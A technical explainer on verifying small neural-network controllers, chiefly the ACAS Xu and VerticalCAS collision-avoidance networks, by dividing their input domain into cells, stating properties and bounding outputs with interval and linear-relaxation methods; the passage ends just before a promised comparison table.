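# Verifying small neural network controllers by dividing their input domain into cells

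## Small networks that can be checked over their whole input domain

A neural network controller is a trained function that takes measurements of a physical system and returns a decision about what the system should do next. Many neural networks take thousands or millions of numbers as input, but some useful controllers take only three or five. With so few inputs, an engineer can divide the controller's whole input domain (the set of inputs for which it has to work) into small regions called cells, and prove that the network behaves as it should on each cell and therefore on the whole domain. A cell is normally a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. A collection of cells that leaves out no part of the domain is called a cover. The approach suits only controllers with few inputs, because the number of cells multiplies with each input added.

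Much of the research has worked on one family of examples: networks meant to replace the lookup tables inside aircraft collision-avoidance systems.

### The ACAS Xu networks

Large commercial aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which alerts pilots to nearby traffic and helps them avoid it. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. The aircraft carrying the system is called the ownship, and the aircraft it must avoid is called the intruder. Once a second, the system recommends a manoeuvre, called an advisory. ACAS Xu has five advisories: clear of conflict, which calls for no turn; weak left and weak right, at 1.5 degrees per second; and strong left and strong right, at 3.0 degrees per second.

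The designers derived these decisions by modelling an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities and each outcome carries a reward or a penalty. They then used dynamic programming to compute a score for every advisory in every state on a grid. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) puts the resulting table at hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning it by a factor of 180 left 600 million numbers (five scores at each of 120 million grid points), which still take up more than 2 GB. A laptop can easily store that, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, and the target for the older computers already in service was under 120 MB.

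A neural network can approximate the table in far less space. The first attempt, a single network of about 600,000 parameters, needed only 2.4 MB but took fifty times as long to run as a table lookup, which is a problem for a system that may have to handle 30 intruders within one second. Julian and his co-authors therefore trained a separate small network for each combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, two of the seven variables that describe an encounter. Five advisories and nine times make 45 networks. Only one of them runs for any given state, which brought the running time back to that of the table.

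The remaining five variables are the inputs to each network. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) takes the operating ranges below from those the designers used in training.

| Variable | Meaning | Values | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft | network input |
| θ | angle to the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π radians | network input |
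| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π radians | network input |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | network input |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | network input |
| τ | time until loss of vertical separation | 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 s | selects the network |
| a_prev | previous advisory | one of the five | selects the network |

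Both angles run counterclockwise, so a positive θ puts the intruder on the left.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) made the public networks famous as a test case for verification. Each of the 45 networks has six hidden layers of 50 units (the compression paper describes layers of 45 units). With 50 units per layer, each network has 13,305 weights and biases. The full set has roughly 600,000, which fit in under 3 MB.

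A hidden unit in one of these networks does very little. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), short for "rectified linear unit": a positive number passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. A whole layer is then

$$z_{i+1} = \max(0,\; W_i z_i + b_i),$$

where the matrix $W_i$ holds the weights, the vector $b_i$ holds the constants, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The output layer leaves out the maximum. A unit is active when its sum is positive and inactive when the ReLU has set it to zero. Once it is settled which units are active, everything left is multiplication by constants and addition, so the network as a whole is a patchwork of flat pieces that join without jumps. There can be a great many pieces. With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns of active and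 inactive, and although most of them never occur, nobody is going to read the network's behaviour off its weights.

The output is five scores, one per advisory, and in the public networks the advisory with the lowest score is selected. Julian and colleagues define their scores so that the highest is selected, as do papers on closely related systems. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* reports that two versions of the networks are in circulation, and that the one in the repository of the Verification of Neural Networks Competition needs its inputs and outputs shifted and rescaled. Using the wrong sign or scaling can produce a correct proof of the wrong statement.

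### What simulation leaves unchecked

When the table is used in flight, the system rounds a measured state to the nearest grid point and looks up the scores there, so the table has only finitely many behaviours and a computer can check them all. A network gives its own answer at every point in between, so it can't be checked this way. Julian and colleagues saw these in-between answers as an advantage because the network interpolates more smoothly, and their simulations gave them some support. Over 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision (horizontal separation under 500 ft while vertical separation is lost) was nearly the same for both, at 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the final networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table.

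But ten million encounters are still finitely many, and the inputs form a continuum. How much can go wrong between two tested points? A network with one input and three hidden units is enough to show it:

$$f(x) = k\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-w) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-2w)].$$

This function is zero everywhere except between $a$ and $a+2w$, where it rises to a peak of height $kw$ and falls back. If no test point lands in that interval, every test returns zero and the peak goes undetected. More tests narrow the gaps between test points but don't close them. Passing any number of tests therefore cannot rule out such a spike in the ACAS Xu networks, though this doesn't imply that they contain one. Julian and colleagues acknowledged that simulation could not guarantee correct behaviour in all states. Simulation is still the way to estimate how often failures happen in a realistic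 mix of encounters, which a proof over a box of inputs does not address.

### The covering argument

To close the gaps, the statement to establish has to be about all the points in a region at once. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard form. For a network $f$, an input set $\mathcal{X}$ and an output set $\mathcal{Y}$, the task is to show that

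$$x \in \mathcal{X} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}.$$

"The network advises strong left" fits this form, with $\mathcal{Y}$ being the set of score vectors in which strong left has the lowest score.

Now let $D$ be the operating domain, let $C_1, \dots, C_N$ be cells, and let $P(x)$ mean that the property holds at the input $x$. The covering argument is

$$D \subseteq C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_N \quad\text{and}\quad \forall i\;\, \forall x \in C_i : P(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \forall x \in D : P(x).$$

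The property holds on all of $D$ because every point of $D$ lies in at least one cell, and the property holds at every point of each cell.

The cells must cover the domain without gaps, but they may overlap or extend beyond it, though this requires some extra proving. Because the cells are independent, they can be checked in parallel, and a cell that is hard to verify does not affect the results for the others. For ACAS Xu there are 45 five-dimensional domains to cover, one for each network. Covering the input domain is enough only for properties that concern one input at a time. Katz and colleagues discuss a kind of robustness that compares the network's outputs at every pair of nearby inputs. Proving it with cells would require covering the space of pairs, which has twice as many dimensions.

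The hard part is proving that the property holds for all x in $C_i$, because a cell, like the whole domain, contains infinitely many points. Dividing the domain makes each proof easier because most ReLU units never change state over a small box. Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan (2019) relied on this in *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* when they analysed the ACAS Xu networks. When the input ranges are small, a majority of the hidden units either pass their sum through unchanged or stay at zero, so the network is nearly a single affine function.

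### Sound and complete

A program that checks a cell can report that the property holds, that it fails, or that the check was inconclusive. A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a real violation. Usage varies slightly between papers, and Liu and colleagues treat eventual termination as a separate condition.

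When a method checks a domain cell by cell, unsoundness is a much more serious flaw than incompleteness. An incomplete method visibly leaves some cells undecided, whereas an unsound one may report a cell as proved when it has not been. Soundness and completeness normally describe an algorithm on paper, and its implementation may not preserve them. Katz and colleagues proved their Reluplex procedure sound and complete, but they implemented it in floating-point arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that, because of rounding error, the implementation is not guaranteed to be sound.

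Sound methods are often incomplete because they use over-approximation. They compute a set that contains every output a cell can produce and perhaps some impossible ones, because this larger set is easier to handle than the exact one. If the whole set satisfies the property, the property is proved for that cell. If part of the set violates it, the check is inconclusive, because that part may contain only impossible outputs.

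The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x. On the cell from −1 to 1, each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding their bounds gives an output range of 0 to 2. The true maximum is 1, because at least one term is always zero, but this calculation cannot prove even that the output is at most 1.5. If the cell is split at zero, one term is zero throughout each half. The same calculation then gives a range of 0 to 1 on both halves, which proves the 1.5 bound for the whole cell.

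### One decision and a whole encounter

Everything so far concerns open-loop properties, which state that for a single evaluation of the network, inputs in a given region give outputs in a given set. Katz and colleagues proved one for the network that handles a previous advisory of clear of conflict and a τ of zero. This network always advises strong right when the intruder is 250 to 400 ft away, roughly 11 to 23 degrees to the left and on an almost opposite heading, and both aircraft are flying at no more than 400 ft/s. The advice is sensible, but every one of those states already counts as a near mid-air collision, because τ is zero and the aircraft are less than 500 ft apart.

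A closed-loop property concerns the controller and the physical system running together over time, such as "no encounter that starts with the intruder out of range ends in a near mid-air collision." Proving it also requires a model of how the aircraft move. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes the ACAS Xu cycle, in which the controller samples the state, computes a turn command within the second, and applies it throughout the following second. The command already in force determines which network runs. A poor advisory may do no harm if the next one corrects it, while a series of advisories that each look reasonable may still put the ownship in danger, for instance by repeatedly reversing its direction. Proving open-loop properties is therefore not enough to show whether the system avoids collisions, and Bak and Tran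 later found that collisions can occur with the early prototype networks.

### VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS

The 45 trained networks are public, but the training data and source code are not. When Jia and Rinard wanted to train their own networks for *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), the developers told them that regulatory reasons prevented the release of either. Without the table, outsiders cannot check how well a network reproduces it or train a better one. The public networks also come from an early prototype. The finished specification, RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu* (2020), runs to 1,935 pages and appeared three years after the Reluplex paper, so theorems about the public networks apply to a research benchmark, not to equipment built to the standard.

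Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, introduced two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. Anyone can generate the systems' tables in a few minutes, train networks on them, and change the design if a proof fails.

VerticalCAS gives the ownship one of nine advisories about climbing or descending. Its state consists of the intruder's relative altitude, the vertical rates of both aircraft, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer trained nine networks, one per previous advisory, and assumed that the intruder flies level, which leaves three inputs. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 units. Together the networks take up 103 KB, replace a 1.22 GB table, and give the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time.

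HorizontalCAS is closer to ACAS Xu, with the same seven variables and the same five turn advisories. Its 40 networks, again with five hidden layers of 25 units, match their table 97.9% of the time. Both systems choose the advisory with the highest score. Unlike ACAS Xu, HorizontalCAS fixes the ownship's speed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s, so each network takes only the distance and the two angles as inputs. This makes a cover much easier to build, but a proof for these networks holds only at those two speeds.

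## Stating the operating domain and the property to prove

An engineer has to state the domain $D$ and the property $P$ exactly before proving anything about a cell. A verifier does not check whether $D$ includes every real encounter or whether $P$ has much to do with collisions.

### Fixing the domain

The range of each input normally comes from the lookup table, since the network was not trained on states outside it. Even closely related systems have different ranges. In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, Irfan, Julian and colleagues give ranges of 499 to 36,656 ft for distance and 100 to 472 ft/s for ownship speed in ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small unmanned aircraft.

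A system may also alter an input before passing it to the network. In VerticalCAS, τ is the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The system treats any τ below 6 seconds as exactly 6, because the policy behind it tends to advise "clear of conflict" once a collision is unavoidable. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues therefore evaluated the network at 6 seconds when they checked the last 6 seconds in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019). A proof about the network's output at 3 seconds would be useless, because the network never receives that value.

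Inputs with only a few possible values multiply the number of domains. ACAS sXu has five previous advisories and ten values of τ, so Irfan and colleagues trained 50 networks, one for each combination. They left five out of their robustness tests because, at τ = 101 seconds, the table's advisory is always "clear of conflict" and a constant can replace the network. In their model of the system, when τ falls between two listed values, the network for the lower value is used. The network for 20 seconds therefore covers every τ from 20 up to 40, and a property that depends on τ has to hold for that whole range.

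Angles cause problems at 180 degrees because π and −π are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the input range. For a property about intruders more than 0.7 radians (about 40 degrees) off the nose, Katz and colleagues needed two boxes, one on each side. Another of their properties concerns an intruder on a nearly opposite heading, but it includes only ψ ≥ 3.10. The headings from −π to −3.10 are adjacent to these, but the network receives very different numbers for them, so the proof does not extend to them. Katz and colleagues also write π as 3.141592, which is slightly too small, so a box that stops there leaves a gap of about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ radians at each end.

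Irfan and colleagues replaced the distance and angle to the intruder with x = ρ cos θ and y = ρ sin θ. This removes the jump in θ, though not the one in ψ, and keeps arctangents and similar functions out of the equations of motion, where they can cause large approximation errors. But the domain is now a square whose corners lie almost 52,000 ft away, well beyond the last entry in the table. A box in the old coordinates also becomes a piece of a ring with two curved sides, which verifiers for linear constraints cannot handle, so Irfan and colleagues replaced the outer arc with its chord and the inner arc with a tangent. The resulting shape lies inside the ring piece, so every counterexample in it is real, but a proof for it doesn't cover the slivers left outside. For a piece 9 degrees wide at the maximum range, the chord cuts off up to 113 ft. To cover the whole piece, the shape needs a tangent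 on the outside and a chord on the inside.

### Hand-written properties

The simplest properties are those that any sensible controller should satisfy. Katz and colleagues wrote ten such properties for the ACAS Xu networks, numbered φ₁ to φ₁₀. Property φ₁ requires the score for clear of conflict to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. Property φ₃ requires that clear of conflict not have the lowest score when the intruder is directly ahead and coming closer.

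| Input | φ₁ | Share of range | φ₃ | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ (ft) | 55,947.691 to 60,760 | 7.9% | 1,500 to 1,800 | 0.49% |
| θ (radians) | any | 100% | −0.06 to 0.06 | 1.9% |
| ψ (radians) | any | 100% | 3.10 to 3.141592 | 0.66% |
| v_own (ft/s) | 1,145 to 1,200 | 5% | 980 to 1,200 | 20% |
| v_int (ft/s) | 0 to 60 | 5% | 960 to 1,200 | 20% |

Multiplying the shares gives the fraction of the five-dimensional domain that each property touches. For φ₁ it is about one part in 5,000, and for φ₃ one part in 40 million. The same calculation for all ten, with the results that Katz and colleagues obtained in 2017, looks like this:

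| Property | Requirement | Networks tested | Fraction of domain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | distant, slow intruder: clear-of-conflict score at most 1,500 | 45 | 1 in 5,000 | proved on 41, timed out on 4 |
| φ₂ | same region: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | 1 in 5,000 | proved on 1, false on 35 |
| φ₃ | intruder ahead and approaching: not clear of conflict | 42 | 1 in 40 million | proved |
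| φ₄ | intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: not clear of conflict | 42 | zero (ψ is fixed at 0) | proved |
| φ₅ | intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | 1 in 176 million | proved |
| φ₆ | intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | 1 | 1 in 2,000 | proved |
| φ₇ | large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | all of it | timed out |
| φ₈ | large vertical separation after weak left: weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | 1 in 920 | false |
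| φ₉ | intruder nearby after weak right: strong left | 1 | 1 in 32 million | proved |
| φ₁₀ | intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | 1 in 29,000 | proved |

Volume is a crude measure, since a small box at close range can matter more than a huge one far away. Still, Reluplex timed out on the only property that spans a whole domain, and the proved properties leave nearly all of each network's behaviour unexamined.

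A failed property can also mean that the property was wrong. Katz and colleagues decided that the 35 violations of φ₂ were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The violation of φ₈ was a real fault. It confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table already seen in simulations, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network. Hand-written properties are good at catching such mistakes, but proving all ten on every network would not rule out a collision.

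### Agreement with the lookup table

The lookup table gives an advisory for nearly every part of the domain, so it can supply far more properties. Irfan and colleagues took the table entries behind each ACAS sXu network, more than 810,000 points, and grouped neighbouring points with the same advisory into clusters. A greedy procedure then covered each cluster with boxes, adding a point to an existing box if the enlarged box would still contain only points of that cluster, and starting a new box otherwise. This gave a median of about 71,000 boxes per network. The property for each box is that the network gives the table's advisory everywhere in the box, including between the table's points.

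Irfan and colleagues ran the verifier Marabou on a random sample of about 1% of the boxes, 36,375 in all. When a box failed, they cut it into four and tried again, stopping when the sides had shrunk to 5% of the full range of each input. Every network had some counterexamples. Across the 45 networks, the median share of the sampled volume that agreed with the table was 99.66%, and the lowest was 67.03%.

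Checking the other 99% of the boxes would still not have covered the whole domain. The boxes deliberately leave out the decision boundaries, because no one expects a network to change its advice at exactly the same place as the table. There are also some gaps between boxes that are unrelated to any boundary. Leaving out the decision boundaries is a serious omission, because wrong advice seems most likely there.

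A network that agrees with the table also repeats the table's flaws, so a network that differs from it is not necessarily less safe. When Irfan and colleagues computed step by step which states the aircraft could reach at one fixed pair of speeds, they could guarantee 1,000 ft of horizontal separation with the networks but only 781 ft with the table.

### Regions derived from the motion of the aircraft

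To judge an advisory without relying on the table, one can work out where the aircraft will go if the pilot follows it. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, did this for the version of ACAS X that gives vertical advice to airliners. They assumed that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, that the intruder keeps its vertical speed, and that the pilot obeys with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. Suppose the advisory is to climb at a speed of at least $v_{lo}$, the present vertical speed is $v$ (below $v_{lo}$), and the minimum acceleration is $a$. If the pilot reacts at once, the slowest climb that still complies is

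$$h_n(t) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{a}{2}t^2 + vt & \text{until } t = (v_{lo}-v)/a,\\[2pt] v_{lo}\,t - \dfrac{(v_{lo}-v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards.}\end{cases}$$

The advisory is safe if at every future moment the aircraft are more than 500 ft apart horizontally or the intruder is more than 100 ft below the path of the ownship's slowest climb. For example, suppose the ownship is in level flight, the intruder is at the same height, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s). The slowest climb gains 100 ft in about 5.6 seconds, so the advisory is safe if the aircraft stay more than 500 ft apart horizontally until then.

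Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that no near mid-air collision occurs as long as every advisory passes this test when the system issues it. The system may change its advice any number of times. The reasoning is an induction, and it is what allows a check of single decisions to give safety over time. Let $I$ be a set of states, and for each state $s$ in $I$ let $A(s)$ be the advisories allowed there. Suppose that

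- every encounter starts in $I$,
- no state in $I$ is a collision, and
- an advisory from $A(s)$ keeps the system inside $I$ until the next decision.

If the system starts in $I$ and the controller always picks an advisory from $A(s)$, the system is in $I$ at every later decision and never reaches a collision. The three conditions concern the physics and the choice of $I$ and $A$, and need to be proved only once. The controller must then be shown to pick an advisory in $A(s)$ for every $s$ in $I$, which is an open-loop property that can be checked cell by cell. The alternative is to follow the reachable states from one decision to the next, as Julian and Kochenderfer did.

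After proving the safe regions correct, Jeannin and colleagues compared them with the advice at all 648,591,384,375 grid points of the ACAS X table. Assuming that the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, they found that at 2.3% of the points, about 15 billion, the table gave advice outside the safe region although safe advice existed. At the other points, either the table's advice was safe or no advice would have passed the check. In one counterexample, the ownship is climbing at 3,000 ft/min towards an intruder 1,200 ft above it, which is descending at the same rate. Without any advice, the two aircraft would have passed through the same height well before they met horizontally. The table advises the ownship not to climb, so it levels off and comes into conflict with the intruder about 20 seconds later. The developers traced this largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing and began improving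 them.

The comparison covers only the grid points. Between them, the system interpolates the scores, so an advisory can have the best score in the middle of a grid cell but not at any of its corners. The test was also too strict for its purpose, because it rejects any advisory that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it forever. ACAS X often gives mild advice early in an encounter and strengthens it later if necessary, and its designers regarded many of the counterexamples as false alarms. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore introduced a weaker condition in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), under which an advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe.

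Julian and colleagues applied the safeable regions to neural networks. They trained nine VerticalCAS networks, larger than those described earlier, with six hidden layers of 45 units and the intruder's vertical speed as a fourth input. The property to prove is that whenever at least one advisory is safeable, the network gives a safeable one. They put this property into a form that Reluplex accepts in several steps. The regions depend on how fast the aircraft approach each other horizontally, which is not an input to the network, so they assumed the worst case, in which the aircraft never regain horizontal separation. They divided the ownship's climb rate into 100 ranges of 2 ft/s and used the least favourable rate in each. They then replaced the curved edges with straight segments, placed so that the unsafe region could only grow, and cut the result into slices, each with lower and upper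 limits on τ and linear lower and upper bounds on the intruder's height.

This produced 42,032 queries, which took 11 hours. Reluplex found counterexamples in 3,957 of them, or 9.41% (the paper prints 9.14%, apparently with two digits swapped). In about two-thirds of these, the network advised "clear of conflict" when it should not have. The straight segments do not seem to cause the counterexamples, because on a subset of the problem Julian and colleagues found exactly 1,476 whether they used finer or coarser segments and whether they enlarged or shrank the unsafe region.

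Many of the other counterexamples lie where two advisories meet. In some places, the region where "climb" is not safeable touches the region where "descend" is not safeable at a single point, and no other advisory is safeable nearby. To satisfy the property, the network would have to switch between the two advisories exactly at that point. No trained network can be expected to do that, so the property is too demanding here. Julian and colleagues suggested checking only states in which at least two advisories are safeable, which leaves the network some room to switch. However, this check ignores states in which exactly one advisory would work, and those states are dangerous.

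### Conditions taken from a safety proof

Jeannin and colleagues worked out their regions by hand for one system. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, present a more general method called VerSAILLE, which starts from an existing proof that a control strategy is safe and extracts the condition that a network has to meet. Both approaches use proofs written in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion.

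The starting point is a proved statement of the form

$$\textit{Init} \;\rightarrow\; [(\textit{ctrl};\, \textit{plant})^*]\; \textit{Safe},$$

which says that if *Init* holds at the start, *Safe* holds after any number of rounds of control and motion. Here *ctrl* is a loose strategy that permits many different actions. For a car following another at constant speed, it might permit full braking at any time, and other accelerations only when the gap and the closing speed satisfy certain inequalities. An existing tool called ModelPlex turns the strategy into a formula $C(s, u)$ that is true exactly when the strategy permits action $u$ in state $s$. The safety proof also supplies an invariant $I(s)$, which describes states that the system never leaves under the strategy. For a network $g$, VerSAILLE then asks a verifier whether any state satisfies

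$$I(s) \,\wedge\, \neg\, C(s, g(s)).$$

If a sound verifier shows that none does, the network takes only actions the strategy permits, and Teuber and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds with the network in place of *ctrl*. The guarantee has no time limit, although the verifier checks only single decisions. The proof uses the same induction as before, with $C$ defining the allowed actions.

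Such a query usually contains polynomials, because the motion is nonlinear, and mixes "and" and "or" in complicated ways, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints in a fixed format. Mosaic, the second part of the work, translates the query into that format. It first encloses each polynomial constraint between linear pieces. It then divides the input space into regions according to which linear constraints hold there, and collects all the unsafe outputs for each region, so that the verifier has to analyse each region only once. In the aircraft study this produced about 19,000 queries, where naive rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

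A counterexample found this way may be an artefact of the linear enclosure. To check it, Mosaic takes the set of inputs around it on which the same ReLU units are active. The network is affine on that set, so an exact solver can test the original polynomials there with only as many unknowns as the network has inputs. Discarding false counterexamples makes the method complete as well as sound.

Teuber and colleagues applied it to VerticalCAS networks with six hidden layers of 45 units, assuming the intruder flies level. The domain covered relative heights within ±8,000 ft, ownship vertical speeds within ±100 ft/s, and τ from 6 to 40 seconds. They took the strategy and invariant from Jeannin and colleagues, using the version that requires each advisory to be safe on its own and assumes the pilot reacts immediately.

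| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none |
| do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none |
| descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
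| strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one failure, the ownship is told to climb at 1,500 ft/min, then the network reverses this to a strong descent, which leads to a near mid-air collision 6 seconds later. The "do not climb" network passed only with the exact test, because the linear enclosure alone had produced false counterexamples.

The two passes are limited in scope. Following Jeannin and colleagues, Teuber and colleagues left clear-of-conflict advisories out of the analysis, which made up most of the failures that Julian and colleagues had found. Each pass also covers only one network's decisions. Once that network changes the advisory, a different one makes the next decision, and six of the eight networks are unsafe. When intruders could climb or descend, a less thorough search found counterexamples for the two safe networks as well. The proof also assumes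 exact real arithmetic. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) later accounted for rounding errors in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to networks that drive cars on a highway.

Of these properties, only those derived from motion or from a safety proof lead to a claim about collisions, and they depend on assumptions about pilots and intruders. Even these properties may not include everything that safety requires, which also matters when judging a finished cover.

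### From a property to a query

A verifier searches for a violation, so the query is the property turned around. Take φ₃ on the network for a previous advisory of clear of conflict and a τ of zero. The networks take rescaled inputs, each shifted and divided by its range, and CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for a platform that passes queries to several verifiers, gives the converted limits. Rounded to five decimals, with the inputs in the order ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int, they are

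$$\begin{aligned} -0.30353 \le x_0 \le -0.29855,\quad & -0.00955 \le x_1 \le 0.00955,\quad 0.49338 \le x_2 \le 0.5,\\ & 0.3 \le x_3 \le 0.5,\quad 0.3 \le x_4 \le 0.5. \end{aligned}$$

The conversion also explains the odd limit of 55,947.691 ft in φ₁, which is simply 0.6 in the network's units.

Let $y_0$ be the score for clear of conflict and $y_1$ to $y_4$ the other four scores. The property says that $y_0$ is not the lowest, so a violation is an input in the box for which

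$$y_0 \le y_1,\quad y_0 \le y_2,\quad y_0 \le y_3,\quad y_0 \le y_4.$$

This is a single query because all four inequalities must hold together. A property such as φ₅, which requires strong right to have the lowest score, fails if any of the other four advisories has an equal or lower score. Checking it takes four queries, and the property holds only if none of them has a solution.

Writing a property with ≤ requires deciding how to treat ties. Under CAISAR's explanation of φ₃, a tie between clear of conflict and another advisory would be acceptable, but under the file it runs, a tie is a violation. The stricter reading is safer unless the engineer knows how the real system breaks ties.

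With a limit of ten minutes, Marabou timed out on this query, but another verifier, nnenum, proved that it has no solution, so φ₃ holds for this network over this box. To check the same requirement over a larger domain, the engineer keeps the output inequalities and changes only the ten input limits from cell to cell.

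## Proving a cell, and splitting it when the proof fails

When an over-approximation is too loose to prove the property on a cell, the verifier can split the cell and try again on each part. Verifiers differ mainly in how they bound the outputs and where they split.

### The prove-or-split loop

```text
to_check = a list of cells that together contain the operating domain
while to_check is not empty:
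    take a cell C from to_check
    compute a set B that contains every output the network can give on C
    if every point of B satisfies the property:
        accept C
    else if the network violates the property at a test point in C:
        report a violation
    else if C has reached the depth limit:
        record C as unresolved
    else:
        cut C in two and put both parts on to_check
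```

Splitting a cell loses none of its inputs, so the finished and waiting cells together always cover the domain. If the loop has accepted every cell and none are waiting, the property holds on the whole domain. Any point in a cell can serve as its test point, and the midpoint is a common choice. A violation at the test point is real, apart from rounding, because it comes from running the network itself. An engineer who only needs a yes or no can stop at the first violation, or let the loop continue to map where the controller fails.

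The order in which the verifier takes cells from the list does not affect which cells pass, but it can affect how soon the verifier finds a violation. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, compared depth-first and breadth-first order on a related search through the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of ten minutes per query. Depth-first search settled about 120 of 180 queries, and breadth-first search settled about 90. Properties that held took a similar time in either order, so the gain came from finding violations sooner. Depth-first search also saves memory by keeping the list short.

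Each cut replaces one cell with two, so going from one cell to N takes N − 1 cuts and 2N − 1 bound computations. Looser bounds are quicker to compute but leave more cells to check, and most of the engineering effort goes into balancing the time per bound against the number of cells.

Without a depth limit, the loop may never end. As a cell shrinks, the excess in its bounds shrinks towards zero, so every small enough cell passes if the property holds everywhere with some margin. But a property that requires a particular advisory has no margin at a decision boundary, where two scores are equal, so cells there can reach the depth limit undecided.

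### Computing the bounds

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to compare the usual methods. The task is to prove that

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 + 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

is at most 1.5 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Write $s$ for $x_1 - x_2$, which ranges from −1 to 1. The first unit is always active or at zero, so its output is simply $s + 1$. The output $y$ therefore equals $1 + s$ when $s$ is negative and 1 otherwise, and its true maximum is 1.

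**Plain intervals** keep a lower and an upper number for each unit. If the values $z_j$ from the previous layer lie between $l_j$ and $u_j$, the largest possible weighted sum is

$$\sum_{w_j > 0} w_j u_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j l_j + b,$$

and swapping the $l_j$ and $u_j$ gives the smallest. Applying the ReLU to both ends gives the range of the unit's output. In the example, the first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the upper bound on $y$ is 2 − 0 = 2. No input comes close to this. The 2 requires $s$ to be 1, while the 0 requires $s$ to be zero or less, and interval arithmetic has forgotten that both units depend on the same $s$.

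**Symbolic intervals** avoid some of this by carrying linear expressions in the inputs instead of numbers. ReluVal, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues published in 2018, made the technique well known. An active unit passes its expression on unchanged, and an inactive unit contributes zero. If a unit's sum can have either sign on the cell, the basic method replaces its expression with a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound equal to the unit's largest possible value. This happens to the second unit on the full square, so the bound is $(s + 1) - 0$, which is again at most 2. Once a cut fixes the sign of that unit's sum, the bound is exact. Where $s$ cannot be negative, for example, the two expressions cancel to $(s + 1) - s = 1$.

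**Linear relaxation** keeps an expression even for an undecided unit, by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines. If the sum $s$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\alpha s \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(s) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(s - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line can have any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, and the choice matters a great deal. In the example,

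$$y \;\le\; (s + 1) - \alpha s \;=\; 1 + (1 - \alpha)s \;\le\; 2 - \alpha.$$

A slope of 0 gives the earlier bound of 2. A slope of ½ gives 1.5, which proves the property without any cuts, and a slope of 1 gives the true maximum.

The table shows all three methods on the same sequence of cells. Each cut halves the longer side, or the $x_1$ side when the two are equal.

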